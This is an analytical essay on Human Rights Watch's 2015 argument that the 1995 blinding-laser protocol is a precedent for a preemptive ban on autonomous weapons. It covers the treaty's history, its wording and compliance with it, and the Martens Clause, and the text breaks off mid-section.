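# Human Rights Watch's case that the blinding laser ban is a model for banning killer robots

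## The 1995 ban on blinding lasers: what it forbids and how it was agreed

The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, a 1995 treaty, prohibits the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently. *Precedent for Preemption*, a November 2015 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, presents the treaty as a model for banning killer robots. It argues that states outlawed blinding lasers while the weapon was still in development and could do the same with autonomous weapons. The strength of the comparison depends first on what states agreed to in 1995 and how close the weapon was to deployment at the time.

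The ban is Protocol IV of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty that sets out its rules on particular weapons in separate protocols. States adopted Protocol IV on 13 October 1995, and it came into force on 30 July 1998. The CCW works by consensus, so any state party can block a decision by objecting. When Human Rights Watch (2015) released its report on 9 November 2015, CCW states were four days away from deciding by consensus whether to continue discussing autonomous weapons.

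The protocol defines a blinding laser weapon as one specifically designed, as its only combat function or one of them, to blind the unaided eye permanently. A fully autonomous weapon would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Campaigners call such weapons killer robots, and diplomats call them lethal autonomous weapon systems. A ban is preemptive if states agree on it before anyone has deployed the weapon or used it in war. The laws of war forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, which is injury to combatants beyond what military purposes require. They also require distinction, the duty to attack only combatants and military objects, never civilians. Where no specific rule applies, a treaty provision called the Martens Clause protects people in war under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience", though lawyers disagree about how much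 force it has on its own.

### The four articles

Article 1 forbids states to use blinding laser weapons or to transfer them to anyone, including armed groups. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, called this the first ban on both the use and the transfer of a conventional weapon. The article protects "unenhanced vision", which means the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. This wording does not cover soldiers looking through binoculars or a rifle scope, who run the greatest risk because the lenses gather more of the beam and concentrate it on the retina.

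Article 2 is broader than Article 1 but less strict. It requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against permanently blinding anyone with any military laser, including the rangefinders that measure the distance to a target and the designators that guide bombs to it. These precautions include training troops. Some delegations told Doswald-Beck (1996) that they could also include fitting eye-safe rangefinders. Doswald-Beck was a senior lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and her *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* describes the negotiations from the ICRC's perspective.

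Article 3 exempts blinding that is an incidental or collateral effect of legitimate laser use, including use against optical equipment. The inclusion of optical equipment is the weakest point in the text. Some electronic sights show their user an image, so a laser can destroy the sensor without reaching anyone's eye. But binoculars let the beam through, so a laser aimed at them blinds the person holding them and leaves the binoculars undamaged. Doswald-Beck argued that such blinding is deliberate and direct, so Article 3 does not exempt it. That is a sensible reading, but a government could dispute it by pointing to the words "unenhanced vision" in Article 1. The European Parliament complained within weeks that the protocol left loopholes for lasers that target optical systems.

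Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision that is seriously disabling, with a threshold of visual acuity below 20/200 with both eyes. A person with such poor sight cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200. Acuity is a poor measure of laser injuries. Professor Marshall, an eye specialist whom the ICRC brought to the talks, explained to delegates that it measures blur, as in cataract, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. A few delegations still insisted on a number so that they could tell whether someone had broken the rule, and one added that its weapons designers needed it too.

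The protocol leaves out much that campaigners wanted. It does not ban states from developing, producing or stockpiling blinding lasers. Ten states asked for a ban on production, but four opposed it, arguing that it would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. The chairman agreed that a production ban would require intrusive inspections. Austria proposed a clause requiring parties to consult one another about compliance. India strongly supported it, but it was also dropped for lack of time.

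The ICRC had proposed a broader rule, beginning "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited", which would have outlawed the act whatever the device. A soldier who used an ordinary rangefinder to blind an enemy would have broken it. Several governments were willing to ban blinding with laser weapons but would not accept a ban that didn't name the weapon, and the ICRC's sentence was not adopted.

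### From a failed resolution to Vienna

Doswald-Beck took part in the negotiations and noted that no comprehensive official record of them existed when she wrote. She writes as an advocate but is frank about what her side failed to get.

The effort to ban blinding lasers began in 1986, when Sweden and Switzerland put a draft resolution before the International Conference of the Red Cross, a periodic meeting of governments and Red Cross societies. The draft treated the use of lasers against people as already illegal because it causes unnecessary suffering. A few states with an interest in such weapons opposed the wording. Most of the others knew nothing about the technology and thought it was science fiction. The conference settled for a general appeal to governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden met the same indifference when it raised the issue at the UN General Assembly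 in 1986 and 1987.

The ICRC then convened four meetings of experts between June 1989 and April 1991. The first brought together weapons specialists, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers to discuss questions including whether anyone was likely to build the weapons in quantity. The second covered the technology and the medical questions. The third compared blindness with other war wounds, because opponents of regulation argued that a soldier is better off blind than dead. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) later answered that an army would blind soldiers to shoot them more easily. At the fourth meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity, disagreed about whether existing law prohibited blinding by laser. The great majority still favoured a specific rule and suggested a new CCW protocol.

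In February 1993 France asked for a conference to review the CCW. Governments wanted the conference so they could tighten the rules on landmines, and only persistent Swedish pressure kept open the possibility of a protocol on anything else. At a preparatory session in August 1994, thirteen states spoke and twelve of them, including Russia and Iran, approved of a ban on blinding by laser. Many added that the ban must not cover rangefinders or target designators.

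By January 1995, when government experts met to negotiate a text, 25 countries supported a protocol. France and Britain had doubts about the wording. Only the United States opposed having a protocol at all, but under the consensus rule one objection could block it.

Two weapons were meanwhile nearing sale. In spring 1995 the Chinese arms company Norinco showed a tripod-mounted "laser disturber", the ZM-87, at a fair in the Philippines. In its sales leaflet, Norinco advertised the weapon's power to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. According to specifications obtained by Human Rights Watch, it could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres, and an eye behind a scope with sevenfold magnification at somewhat under five. The American weapon, the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), was mounted on an M16 rifle. The US Army described it as a device for finding and disabling enemy optics,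 but acknowledged that it could burn out a human retina at 3,000 feet. Doswald-Beck thought the two products helped the campaign, because many ministries had believed such weapons were far off, if they came at all, and could now see them for sale to more than a few rich armies.

The US government had been under pressure since the winter, when Senator Patrick Leahy and Congressmen Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums wrote to President Clinton and his secretaries of state and defense in support of a ban. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published a report on ten American laser weapon programmes, five of them active. The report prompted a high-level review in the Pentagon. Fifty-one members of Congress signed another letter on 31 July.

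Defense Secretary William Perry announced the reversal on 1 September, three weeks before the review conference. He said his department prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations for such a ban. The day before, the military had awarded a $16.8 million contract for fifty LCMS units and twenty-five training versions.

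Human Rights Watch welcomed the change but distrusted its wording, which it thought could allow every laser weapon programme the United States already had. It also cited press reports that Perry had found little support among senior officers for blinding as a method of warfare, and that one of his officials had spoken of a weapon with "no ascertainable military requirements". That remark suggests the concession may not have been hard to make.

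The conference opened in Vienna on 25 September. Ambassador Hoffmann of Germany, who chaired the laser talks, set aside four half-days for them. China had not yet given an opinion on a ban, but its delegate told the first session he was ready to negotiate. The United States proposed a text based on Perry's sentence, and that text became the core of Article 1.

Delegates disagreed over the word "specifically". France took it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with a second function. Britain preferred "primarily". The Americans explained that a weapon would count even if blinding was only one of its functions, and the ICRC pressed them to write that explanation into the article. The article therefore covers lasers designed to blind as their sole combat function or as one of several. This wording was probably the most useful thing the ICRC won in Vienna, since makers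 could describe a weapon like the LCMS as a tool against optics.

Article 2 caused more difficulty. The January draft would have prohibited anyone from using a laser beam to blind people as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States objected that soldiers using rangefinders might blind someone by accident and face war crimes charges, and they wanted the duty to fall on states instead. Germany replied that the people to worry about were the potential victims. It then offered a text that prohibited *ordering* the use of lasers to blind. Critics of this text included China, which found it too weak because it would not cover a soldier who blinded someone on his own initiative.

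Late on 3 October Sweden held informal talks with a few delegations, which produced the duty to take feasible precautions. The reference to optical equipment in Article 3 appeared the same evening, apparently as a condition of some delegations' consent. The states involved presented the package as the only one possible. Nobody contested it on 5 October, though fifteen governments stated for the record that they would have preferred something stricter. The conference had been called to negotiate on landmines, but those talks broke down.

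### Lasers in war before the ban

Doswald-Beck wrote that Protocol IV was the first treaty since 1868, when states renounced small exploding bullets, to prohibit a weapon before its use on the battlefield. Peters, who attended the conference for Human Rights Watch, wrote more cautiously that the weapon was banned "before its widescale deployment". Doswald-Beck's claim is defensible for the weapon that Article 1 defines, but much less so for blinding by laser in general, because armies had taken lasers to war for years and some of those lasers had probably blinded soldiers.

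Britain's case is the best documented. Defence Secretary Michael Heseltine told Margaret Thatcher in a memo that the navy had rushed a laser to the Falklands in 1982 to dazzle low-flying Argentine pilots. Laser Focus World's *UK laser weapons* dates the memo to 17 January 1983, and the BBC's *UK deployed Falklands 'dazzle' laser, documents show* quotes him as writing that the weapon "was not used in action". The programme continued, and in Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, a minister defended laser dazzle devices on Royal Navy ships as a "non-lethal means of self-defence". Yet in January 1995 the then Defence Secretary told the Commons only that Britain had looked into temporary dazzle effects in 1983, tested one system and discontinued the tests. Unless he meant a different device, his answer omitted both the Falklands deployment and the devices on Royal Navy ships.

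Doswald-Beck listed this Laser Dazzle Sight as the only blinding laser that any state had deployed, while ministers called it a dazzler. Both may be right, because the same beam can burn a retina at short range and only dazzle at long range. But whether Article 1 bans a laser depends on what its designers intended.

A graver allegation is that Iraqi lasers caused more than 4,000 eye casualties among Iranian soldiers in the war of 1980 to 1988, enough to suggest that Iraq used some of the lasers specifically to injure. Writers on the subject cite a "1997 CIA document" for this claim. The passage appears at the end of GulfLINK's *Iraqi Chemical Warfare Data* (1997), a file in a US government archive of declassified Gulf War papers, and has no date, named author or source. 1997 is only the year the file was released online. GulfLINK's *The Central Intelligence Agency Collection* (1997) lists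 it among those the archive posted on 29 January 1997. The text was probably written around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, because it predicts which lasers Iraq "can be expected to deploy" and warns aircrews about them.

There is no visible evidence for the figure of 4,000. *Iraq*, a page on a laser-safety website, traces the story to a US military medical intelligence report of August 1990, which describes the injuries but does not give the number. The defence analyst John Pike told the site that the CIA text was authentic but that its origin was hard to establish.

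The evidence for the injuries themselves is better. Human Rights Watch's 1995 report quoted the same medical intelligence centre as calling laser eye injuries in that war "highly probable". *Anti-Personnel Lasers*, a 1998 page from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), attributes them most likely to rangefinders on Iraqi tanks, which crews may have turned on Iranian troops to blind them. It found no confirmation of reports that Iraq had fielded lasers as antipersonnel weapons. If that is what happened, the Iranian casualties are not a counterexample to the claim about Article 1, because rangefinders are not designed to blind, even if crews use them that way. The ICRC's broader wording would have covered such use.

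*Laser Eye Injuries in Military Occupations* (Harris, Lincoln and colleagues, 2003) collects similar reports from other wars. Chinese doctors described laser eye injuries in the Sino-Vietnamese war of the late 1970s, and Soviet forces reportedly used lasers against Afghan fighters. The evidence is much stronger for an American case from the Gulf War. A 24-year-old soldier was watching a position three kilometres away through a 7x scope when he saw an orange-red flash. He bled beneath the retina and still had a blind spot in the centre of his vision six months later, and the military medically discharged him. The suspected source was a ruby laser, a type used in rangefinders.

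Laser Wars' *That Time the Soviet Union Allegedly Used Lasers to Blind Mujahideen Fighters* quotes a CIA report on the Afghan incidents. In it, the agency predicted that Moscow would field "dedicated" blinding lasers in the coming years, which implies that it did not think Moscow had yet done so. The United States came closer, sending two laser weapons, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War, but according to Human Rights Watch its forces did not use them there.

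### Compliance since 1995

On 5 October 1995, the day delegates finished the text in Vienna, the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered the LCMS cancelled. The full programme would have bought about 2,500 at $85,000 to $100,000 each. Officially the LCMS was an anti-optics weapon, a type that Article 3 appears not to prohibit, so the United States gave up more than the text required. Doswald-Beck took this as a sign that states would follow the protocol's purpose rather than exploit its loopholes. She also reported indications that Norinco had taken its laser off the market. Part of the American project seems to have survived in a harmless form. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare* describes a successor that uses a low-powered laser to find enemy optics by their reflections.

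Some in the US Army read the ban narrowly. In a preliminary analysis dated 1 November 1995, the Army lawyer W. Hays Parks concluded that states had meant to prohibit only the mass blinding of combatants, which would have let a soldier blind one enemy at a time. Peters found this among the most disturbing claims in the analysis. Perry rejected it in May 1996, writing to Congressman Evans that both the treaty and his department's policy protected individual combatants.

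Armed forces still buy lasers that dazzle. In May 2018, the manufacturer B.E. Meyers announced that the US Marine Corps would buy 1,653 of them, according to *Laser blinding weapons*, a page on the same laser-safety website. Each has a rangefinder and automatically cuts its power when a person or object comes near the beam. The protocol permits such devices as long as they are not designed to blind permanently, though Article 2 still requires precautions in their use. Doswald-Beck warned that any laser that blinds temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one, and the automatic power control is meant to address this risk.

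It is harder to establish whether any state has built or used a true blinding weapon since 1995. The 2015 report states as fact that nobody has ever produced such weapons or used them in armed conflict, and suggests that the stigma of the ban may have helped, but it cites no evidence for the first claim. As of 2018, the laser-safety website could not give the status of weapons intended to blind enemy troops. Protocol IV does not provide for inspectors who could find out, and a party could quietly build and store blinding lasers without breaching it.

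Membership of the ban has grown slowly, from 99 states in February 2011 to 111 in March 2025. The parent convention had 128 parties by then, according to *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, the register kept by the UN disarmament office (UNODA). Iran, which spoke in favour of the ban in 1994, had not joined the convention.

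## What the 2015 report argues

*Precedent for Preemption* is an 18-page memorandum to the CCW delegates who met in Geneva in November 2015. Its lead author, Bonnie Docherty, taught at Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and was a senior researcher in Human Rights Watch's arms division. Three students contributed research, according to the clinic's accompanying press release, *Ramp Up Action to Ban Killer Robots* (2015). Human Rights Watch co-founded and coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so the memorandum argues for one side. Delegates had four days to read it before their decision.

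By then states had held nine days of informal talks on autonomous weapons over two years. Human Rights Watch asked them to set up an open-ended group of experts in November 2015 that would spend at least three weeks on the subject the following year. It also asked them to authorise negotiations on a protocol banning the weapons at the review conference in December 2016, with the aim of finishing within one or two years. States moved more slowly. They recommended an expert group only after another week of informal meetings in April 2016, according to *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* by Wendell Wallach, who testified at the meetings and supports a ban.

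The report's evidence comes mainly from four sets of documents: the reports of the ICRC's expert meetings of 1989 to 1991, working papers from the preparatory talks for the 1995 conference, the summary records of the conference itself, and regional documents such as a European Parliament resolution. These are good sources for the reasons governments gave in public, but weaker evidence of what changed anyone's mind, because delegates settled the hardest wording in private. Even Doswald-Beck could not say how the final text of Article 2 came out of those private talks.

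Delegates had already received a shorter memorandum with much the same message, Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014). It drew five lessons: preemptive bans are not new, public revulsion can lead to them, they can work, they don't interfere with civilian and related military technology, and the ICRC and campaign groups are useful to the process. Human Rights Watch credits a 2015 version of this paper in a footnote and adds far more documentary evidence. Mines Action Canada's claim that delegates put military considerations aside because the humanitarian ones were overwhelming fits the record poorly. It had itself explained a page earlier that many major powers could accept the ban because Sweden and others agreed to limit it to antipersonnel weapons.

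### The argument in premises

Human Rights Watch does not set out its argument formally, but it has roughly this structure:

1. In 1995 states banned blinding lasers before anyone had deployed them.
2. Five concerns helped persuade them: the Martens Clause, harm to civilians, proliferation, unclear law and the protection of legitimate technology.
3. Fully autonomous weapons raise the same concerns, and raise some of them more strongly.
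4. So states can ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone deploys them.
5. So states should ban them before anyone deploys them.

The first premise is defensible if it covers only lasers designed to blind, though a claim the ICRC made at the time casts doubt on it. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reports that during the Vienna conference the ICRC described an American soldier, blinded in the Kuwaiti desert in 1991 by a flash from an Iraqi bunker, as one of the first known victims of the blinding laser weapon. If the ICRC was right, the ban came slightly too late to be preemptive. The premise still holds if the flash came from a rangefinder, as doctors suspected in a similar case from the same war.

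Four of the five concerns in the second premise are reasons for a ban. The fifth, protecting legitimate technology, was a reason to oppose one, so it belongs in the argument as an objection that states managed to answer.

Between steps 4 and 5, the argument moves from what countries can do to what they should do. The press release makes this move in a few lines, from the claim that the laser ban shows a prohibition on future weapons "is possible" to Docherty's statement that countries "should adopt the same solution". The step needs another premise, that these concerns are good enough reasons to give up whatever military or humanitarian benefits autonomous weapons might bring. A precedent cannot establish that premise, but Human Rights Watch had argued for it in earlier reports, and the memorandum mostly summarises those arguments, citing the reports in its footnotes.

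Step 4 is also ambiguous. If "can" means that the CCW allows states to ban a weapon nobody has used, Protocol IV proves the claim. If it means that states could realistically agree to a ban, the same concerns would have to weigh as heavily against whatever armies hope to gain from autonomous weapons. In 1995 the American military, at least, seems to have had little use for blinding.

### Civilians, proliferation and unclear law

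Human Rights Watch argues that blinding lasers and killer robots both offend the principles behind the Martens Clause, and that this can justify a ban. The other parallels it draws between the two weapons depend less on legal theory.

Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would endanger civilians. Combatants in current wars often blend in with the population, and the organisation doubts that a machine would understand human behaviour well enough to tell them from civilians. It also doubts that a machine could judge proportionality, the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage of an attack. Machines would also lack the compassion that can restrain a human soldier from harming civilians, it argues.

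The memorandum quotes the ICRC's warning that laser weapons could blind "large numbers of soldiers or civilians". Austria asked governments to protect innocent civilians from future suffering. Switzerland told the conference that "nobody had ever lost a war by remaining human".

This is the weakest of the parallels on the 1995 side. The conference was mainly about landmines, which do kill civilians indiscriminately, and some of the quoted speeches were probably about mines at least as much as lasers. According to a footnote in the report, Mexico was referring to both. In the words quoted, Denmark asked for stricter provisions to protect civilians and did not mention lasers. By Doswald-Beck's account, officials readily accepted that civilians needed protection, but many could not see why there should be limits on what one may do to an enemy soldier in combat. The ICRC found lasers harder to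 campaign against because they are not indiscriminate and would not kill, so the campaign had to rely mainly on the suffering of soldiers.

Human Rights Watch concedes that autonomous weapons threaten civilians far more than blinding lasers did, and concludes that humanitarian arguments should count for more this time. That may well be right, but it means the case for a ban depends less on the laser precedent.

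The evidence on proliferation is better. At the ICRC's meetings in 1990 and 1991, experts predicted that blinding lasers would inevitably spread if states allowed their development, partly because they would be light and easy to carry. The ICRC told the Vienna conference that the lasers would "cost no more than an ordinary rifle" and that manufacturers were about to export them on a large scale. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, then UN Secretary-General, was especially worried about terrorists. The experts also argued that any advantage rich countries gained from owning the lasers first would last 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch says this reasoning helped convince militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon.

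The treaty's ban on transfers is some evidence that delegates cared about proliferation. Austria proposed the ban, arguing that a party might otherwise pass the weapon to a state outside the protocol, which could then use it. Several delegations did not want to add another subject when agreeing on use was already difficult. Most backed Austria, however, and the doubters sought new instructions from their capitals, which they probably would not have done if they had not cared about proliferation.

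On autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch relies on a July 2015 open letter signed by more than 3,000 artificial intelligence and robotics researchers and 17,000 other people. The signatories predicted that the weapons would need no costly or rare materials, would reach the black market and would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, had warned in 2013 that governments might use such weapons to suppress demonstrations. Human Rights Watch adds that a dictator's robots would never mutiny if ordered to commit war crimes.

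The low cost of autonomous weapons makes a ban more urgent but also harder to enforce. Wallach expects people to assemble these weapons from civilian technology and concludes that nobody can effectively stop their spread. Human Rights Watch replies that only an absolute ban will keep the weapons from parties that would ignore milder rules. Such parties would presumably ignore a ban too, so it would have to restrain their suppliers. It is less reasonable to hope for that with software and commercial drones than it was with specialised lasers made in arms factories.

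The third parallel concerns the law. In 1995 governments disagreed about whether blinding lasers were already illegal. India thought they were, and that a protocol should therefore say so. Argentina wanted a protocol because it thought no existing instrument covered them. Human Rights Watch reported that year that American military lawyers had concluded it was lawful to blind an enemy deliberately.

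Sweden's *Blinding weapons* (1994), a four-page memorandum to the experts preparing the conference, makes the best case for a specific rule. Although Sweden had long considered the lasers illegal, it argued that "a general principle does not suffice" for deciding whether a particular new weapon is legal, and that a treaty should state the answer explicitly. This let states support the same text without first agreeing on what the old law meant.

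Governments disagree in a similar way about autonomous weapons. Some think the existing laws of war are adequate, and some commentators expect engineers to build machines that can follow them. Human Rights Watch appeals to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay action against a likely and serious harm. It says a specific ban would make the dispute over legality "moot". That is too optimistic, because a new treaty would settle whether fully autonomous weapons are legal, but lawyers would still argue about which weapons are fully autonomous. Wallach describes how widely definitions differed in 2016. Britain took autonomy to imply something close to human abilities, while some people thought a commander who specified a target before launch had already exercised meaningful human control.

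### Protecting legitimate technology

Human Rights Watch responds to concerns about overreach by saying that a ban would not restrict self-driving cars or remotely controlled armed drones. The ban would stop research only on technology that could be used solely in fully autonomous weapons or that developers explicitly intended for them.

The same fear was the main American objection to Protocol IV. Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, told the preparatory meeting in January 1995 that the difficulties for legitimate battlefield lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits", according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. By September the United States was willing to accept a ban that did not restrict lasers for targeting, range-finding or countering optical devices. Japan wanted to keep lasers for guidance and measurement. Sweden had already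 promised not to interfere with military laser technology in general, saying that no modern army, including its own, would accept such interference.

Human Rights Watch concludes that the negotiators were right, because armies still drop laser-guided bombs and surgeons use lasers to correct eyesight. The bombs are a fair example, since governments had asked for protection for exactly that kind of weapon. The surgery proves very little, because Protocol IV does not restrict the development or production of any laser and so could hardly have held back medicine.

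Human Rights Watch wants a ban on autonomous weapons to cover development, and the treaties on chemical and biological weapons are better precedents for that than the blinding laser ban. The 2015 memorandum mentions these treaties only in a footnote on this point. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) gives them more attention, pointing out that the chemical treaty applies only to toxic chemicals and equipment designed for use as weapons.

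### Article 1 rewritten for autonomous weapons

How much legitimate technology a ban protects depends on its wording. Article 1 of the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) identifies the weapon by what its designers meant it to do. The 2015 memorandum contains no draft treaty, but if its definition of a fully autonomous weapon takes the place of the reference to blindness, the article becomes roughly this:

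> States shall not use weapon systems specifically designed, as their only combat function or as one of several, to select and engage targets without meaningful human control, or transfer such systems to anyone.

The article clearly permits remotely piloted drones. A pilot on the ground picks the target and fires, and the aircraft has no means of doing either by itself.

A ship's automatic missile defence is a harder case. The American Phalanx gun detects an incoming missile with its own sensors and shoots it down. Its designers meant it to select and engage targets, so its legality depends on whether anyone has meaningful control over it. Docherty (2020), in *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, thought a treaty would probably not restrict it. Phalanx works within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, it fires at munitions, not people, and a human can override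 it. Wallach would instead list missile defences as an exception. Either solution would take some drafting, but the relevant facts are mostly about the design, and other governments can learn them.

The article fails on the loitering munition, a small expendable aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. The Israeli manufacturer IAI sells the Mini Harpy, which carries a seven-kilogram warhead and can stay in the air for at least 80 minutes. Buyers can have it with a "man in the loop" or with "fully autonomous operation as an option". As written, the article prohibits the Mini Harpy even if every army that buys it keeps an operator in charge, because autonomous attack is one of its functions. The words "one of several" cover it, just as the corresponding words in Protocol IV cover a dual-purpose laser.

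But a manufacturer could sell the same aircraft without the autonomous mode, and the customer could install it later. Wallach notes that the difference may be "a few lines of code or a switch", which a government could remove before an inspection and put back afterwards. The manufacturer could also describe the product differently.

*Loitering munitions* (Bode and Watts, 2023) describes a similar case involving the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition. Its maker, STM, advertised it as having "both autonomous and manual modes". In March 2021 a UN panel reported that forces allied with the Libyan government had used it the year before, apparently without human control. STM then insisted that an operator carried out its missions in full. Outsiders know these weapons largely from what their makers publish, so they would have to apply a test of design purpose by comparing marketing material.

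Even an attack might not prove that a weapon was autonomous, because an explosion looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target. Wallach thinks the use of a blinding laser is fairly easy to prove, since the injury is the evidence. The design test therefore works well for a weapon limited by its hardware, but badly for one whose behaviour depends on a software setting.

Docherty's 2020 proposal partly addresses this problem. It would ban weapons that lack meaningful human control by design, and weapons that select human beings as targets, whether or not anyone controls them. Weapons that can operate with or without meaningful human control would be subject to rules on use. For instance, operators might have to understand the system before activating it, or limit where and how long it operates. The proposal also includes a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over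 the use of force. Human Rights Watch explained that this duty, as a rule about conduct, would still apply to technologies that nobody had foreseen.

Such a rule resembles the broader ban on blinding that the ICRC failed to win in 1995. Protocol IV therefore offers only a weaker example for the part of the treaty that would cover the switchable drone, namely Article 2, which requires feasible precautions.

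### The differences that Human Rights Watch concedes

Human Rights Watch admits at the end of the memorandum that the comparison is imperfect because the two weapons raise different legal problems. Blinding lasers threatened to cause unnecessary suffering, mostly to soldiers whom an enemy could lawfully attack, while autonomous weapons would have trouble distinguishing soldiers from civilians, as the law requires. Human Rights Watch finds some overlap, since a machine might also fail to recognise that a soldier was wounded and out of the fight.

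The weapons also differ in scope, since a blinding laser is one type of weapon and "fully autonomous weapon" covers a broad class. Wallach goes further and says that lethal autonomy is a set of features that engineers can add to many weapons, perhaps all, rather than a weapon itself. Human Rights Watch repeated its concession in 2020 but maintained that Protocol IV shows that states can ban some uses of an emerging technology while allowing others.

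The report considers the most important difference between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons to be their effect on warfare. Blinding lasers would have been new but would not have changed warfare very much, while autonomous weapons might be what a 2015 open letter called the "third revolution" in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. Human Rights Watch foresees an arms race, new imbalances of power and harm on a much larger scale, and it thinks that rules written to restrain people may no longer be adequate.

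The report concludes that the differences between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons make a ban more pressing. The difference in effect supports this conclusion about what states should do, because a more dangerous weapon gives them a stronger reason to act. But the breadth of the class of autonomous weapons mainly makes a ban harder to write. States also may not be more likely to accept a ban because it is more pressing. Human Rights Watch itself predicts that most of them would want autonomous weapons in order to keep up with their enemies.

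## Whether the Martens Clause can justify a ban

The Martens Clause is the first of the five parallels in the 2015 report. Human Rights Watch argues that because the talks on blinding lasers ended in a binding treaty, humanity and public conscience "can be used as a justification for a preemptive ban". This argument is plausible if "justification" means a good reason to ban a weapon, but much less plausible if it means a legal duty.

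The clause takes its name from Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. States put it in the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 and restated it in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Under the 1977 version, international law still protects both soldiers and civilians when no treaty rule applies, through principles that rest on custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

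In 1948, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg called the clause "much more than a pious declaration". In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said the clause had been an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. But the court did not hold that nuclear weapons were illegal in all circumstances.

### Existing law or a reason to make new law

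Some lawyers treat humanity and public conscience as legal standards in their own right, so a weapon that offends either is unlawful even if no treaty mentions it. A 2006 ICRC guide to reviewing new weapons takes roughly this position. Others think the two principles only help interpret other rules. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese wrote that when a rule in the laws of war is unclear, lawyers should read it in the way that best fits humanity and public conscience. Theodor Meron, another scholar whom Human Rights Watch cites, wrote that the clause began as "supplementary or residual protection" rooted in both morality and law.

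Human Rights Watch says states should apply the clause to new weapons on either reading. But governments can also treat humanity and public conscience as reasons to negotiate a treaty, without first deciding, as a judge would have to, whether the clause is binding.

The laser ban is mainly a precedent for this political use of the clause. None of Protocol IV's four articles mentions humanity or public conscience, and the governments that accepted it disagreed about whether blinding by laser was already illegal. The existence of a ban can suggest that the older law allowed the weapon. In a United States (1988) memorandum of law, the Army's chief lawyer argued that if antipersonnel lasers were already illegal, "no further regulation would be necessary". The ICRC reprints the memorandum in a casebook and asks students whether Protocol IV strengthens the American argument or confirms that states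 found such weapons contrary to the laws of humanity. The treaty is consistent with either answer, because states sometimes write down a rule they believe already binds them, as Sweden wanted to do with lasers.

The ICRC said in 1995 that existing law prohibited blinding as a method of warfare, but it based this on the rule against unnecessary suffering. Carnahan (1996), in *Unnecessary Suffering, the Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons*, replied that the ICRC was wrong. Carnahan, a retired US Air Force lawyer, is named on the 1988 memorandum as one of the officers who coordinated it. He thought customary law forbids only suffering that brings no real military advantage, and that where suffering and advantage need careful weighing, states usually have to negotiate a new limit. On this view, public conscience could still lead to a ban, but only by persuading governments first.

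### How much the clause mattered in 1995

The best evidence that the clause itself played a part comes from two remarks about what the law should become, made at the ICRC's expert meeting in April 1991. Doswald-Beck told the participants that states could restrict a weapon for policy reasons and should pay particular attention to the Martens Clause when doing so. Another participant took "public conscience" to refer to what people see as "inhumane or socially unacceptable".

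Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), a longer report on autonomous weapons, adds that the experts at the ICRC's meetings largely agreed that blinding lasers would offend custom, humanity and public conscience. Yet in 1991 the experts were divided on whether the law already prohibited these lasers. If both accounts are right, some experts must have thought a weapon could offend public conscience and still be legal. That is evidence against treating the clause as an independent standard, but not against using it to argue for a treaty.

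The evidence from the Vienna conference is weaker. The 2015 report quotes speakers who called the lasers "inhumane", "abhorrent to the conscience of humanity" and "unacceptable in the modern world". According to its footnotes, they represented Human Rights Watch itself, the UN Development Programme and Christoffel-Blindenmission, a charity for blind people, none of which had a vote. Among governments, Chile hoped the conference would find ways to prevent "inhumane technologies", and China praised the ban on an "inhumane weapon" in May 1996, more than six months after states had adopted it. These statements show that delegates were willing to discuss the issue in moral terms, but neither government mentions the Martens Clause in the words quoted.

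The ICRC's public campaign came closer to the language of the Martens Clause. In September 1994 it published an eight-page brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with a photograph of soldiers blinded by gas on the cover. The brochure appealed to the conscience of humanity to outlaw intentional blinding before lasers had produced many victims. The World Medical Association and several veterans' and blind people's organisations joined the call for a ban, and most of the resulting press coverage was favourable. Still, the European Parliament, the Organization of African Unity and the Inter-Parliamentary Union took up lasers during discussions about landmines.

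### The European Parliament's two resolutions

Human Rights Watch misdates the quotation that most clearly invokes the clause. The text of the 2015 report has the European Parliament declaring in June 1995 that deliberate blinding contravened "established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience". But the footnote cites a resolution of 4 December 1995 on the failure of the mines and lasers conference in Vienna, which had not begun in June.

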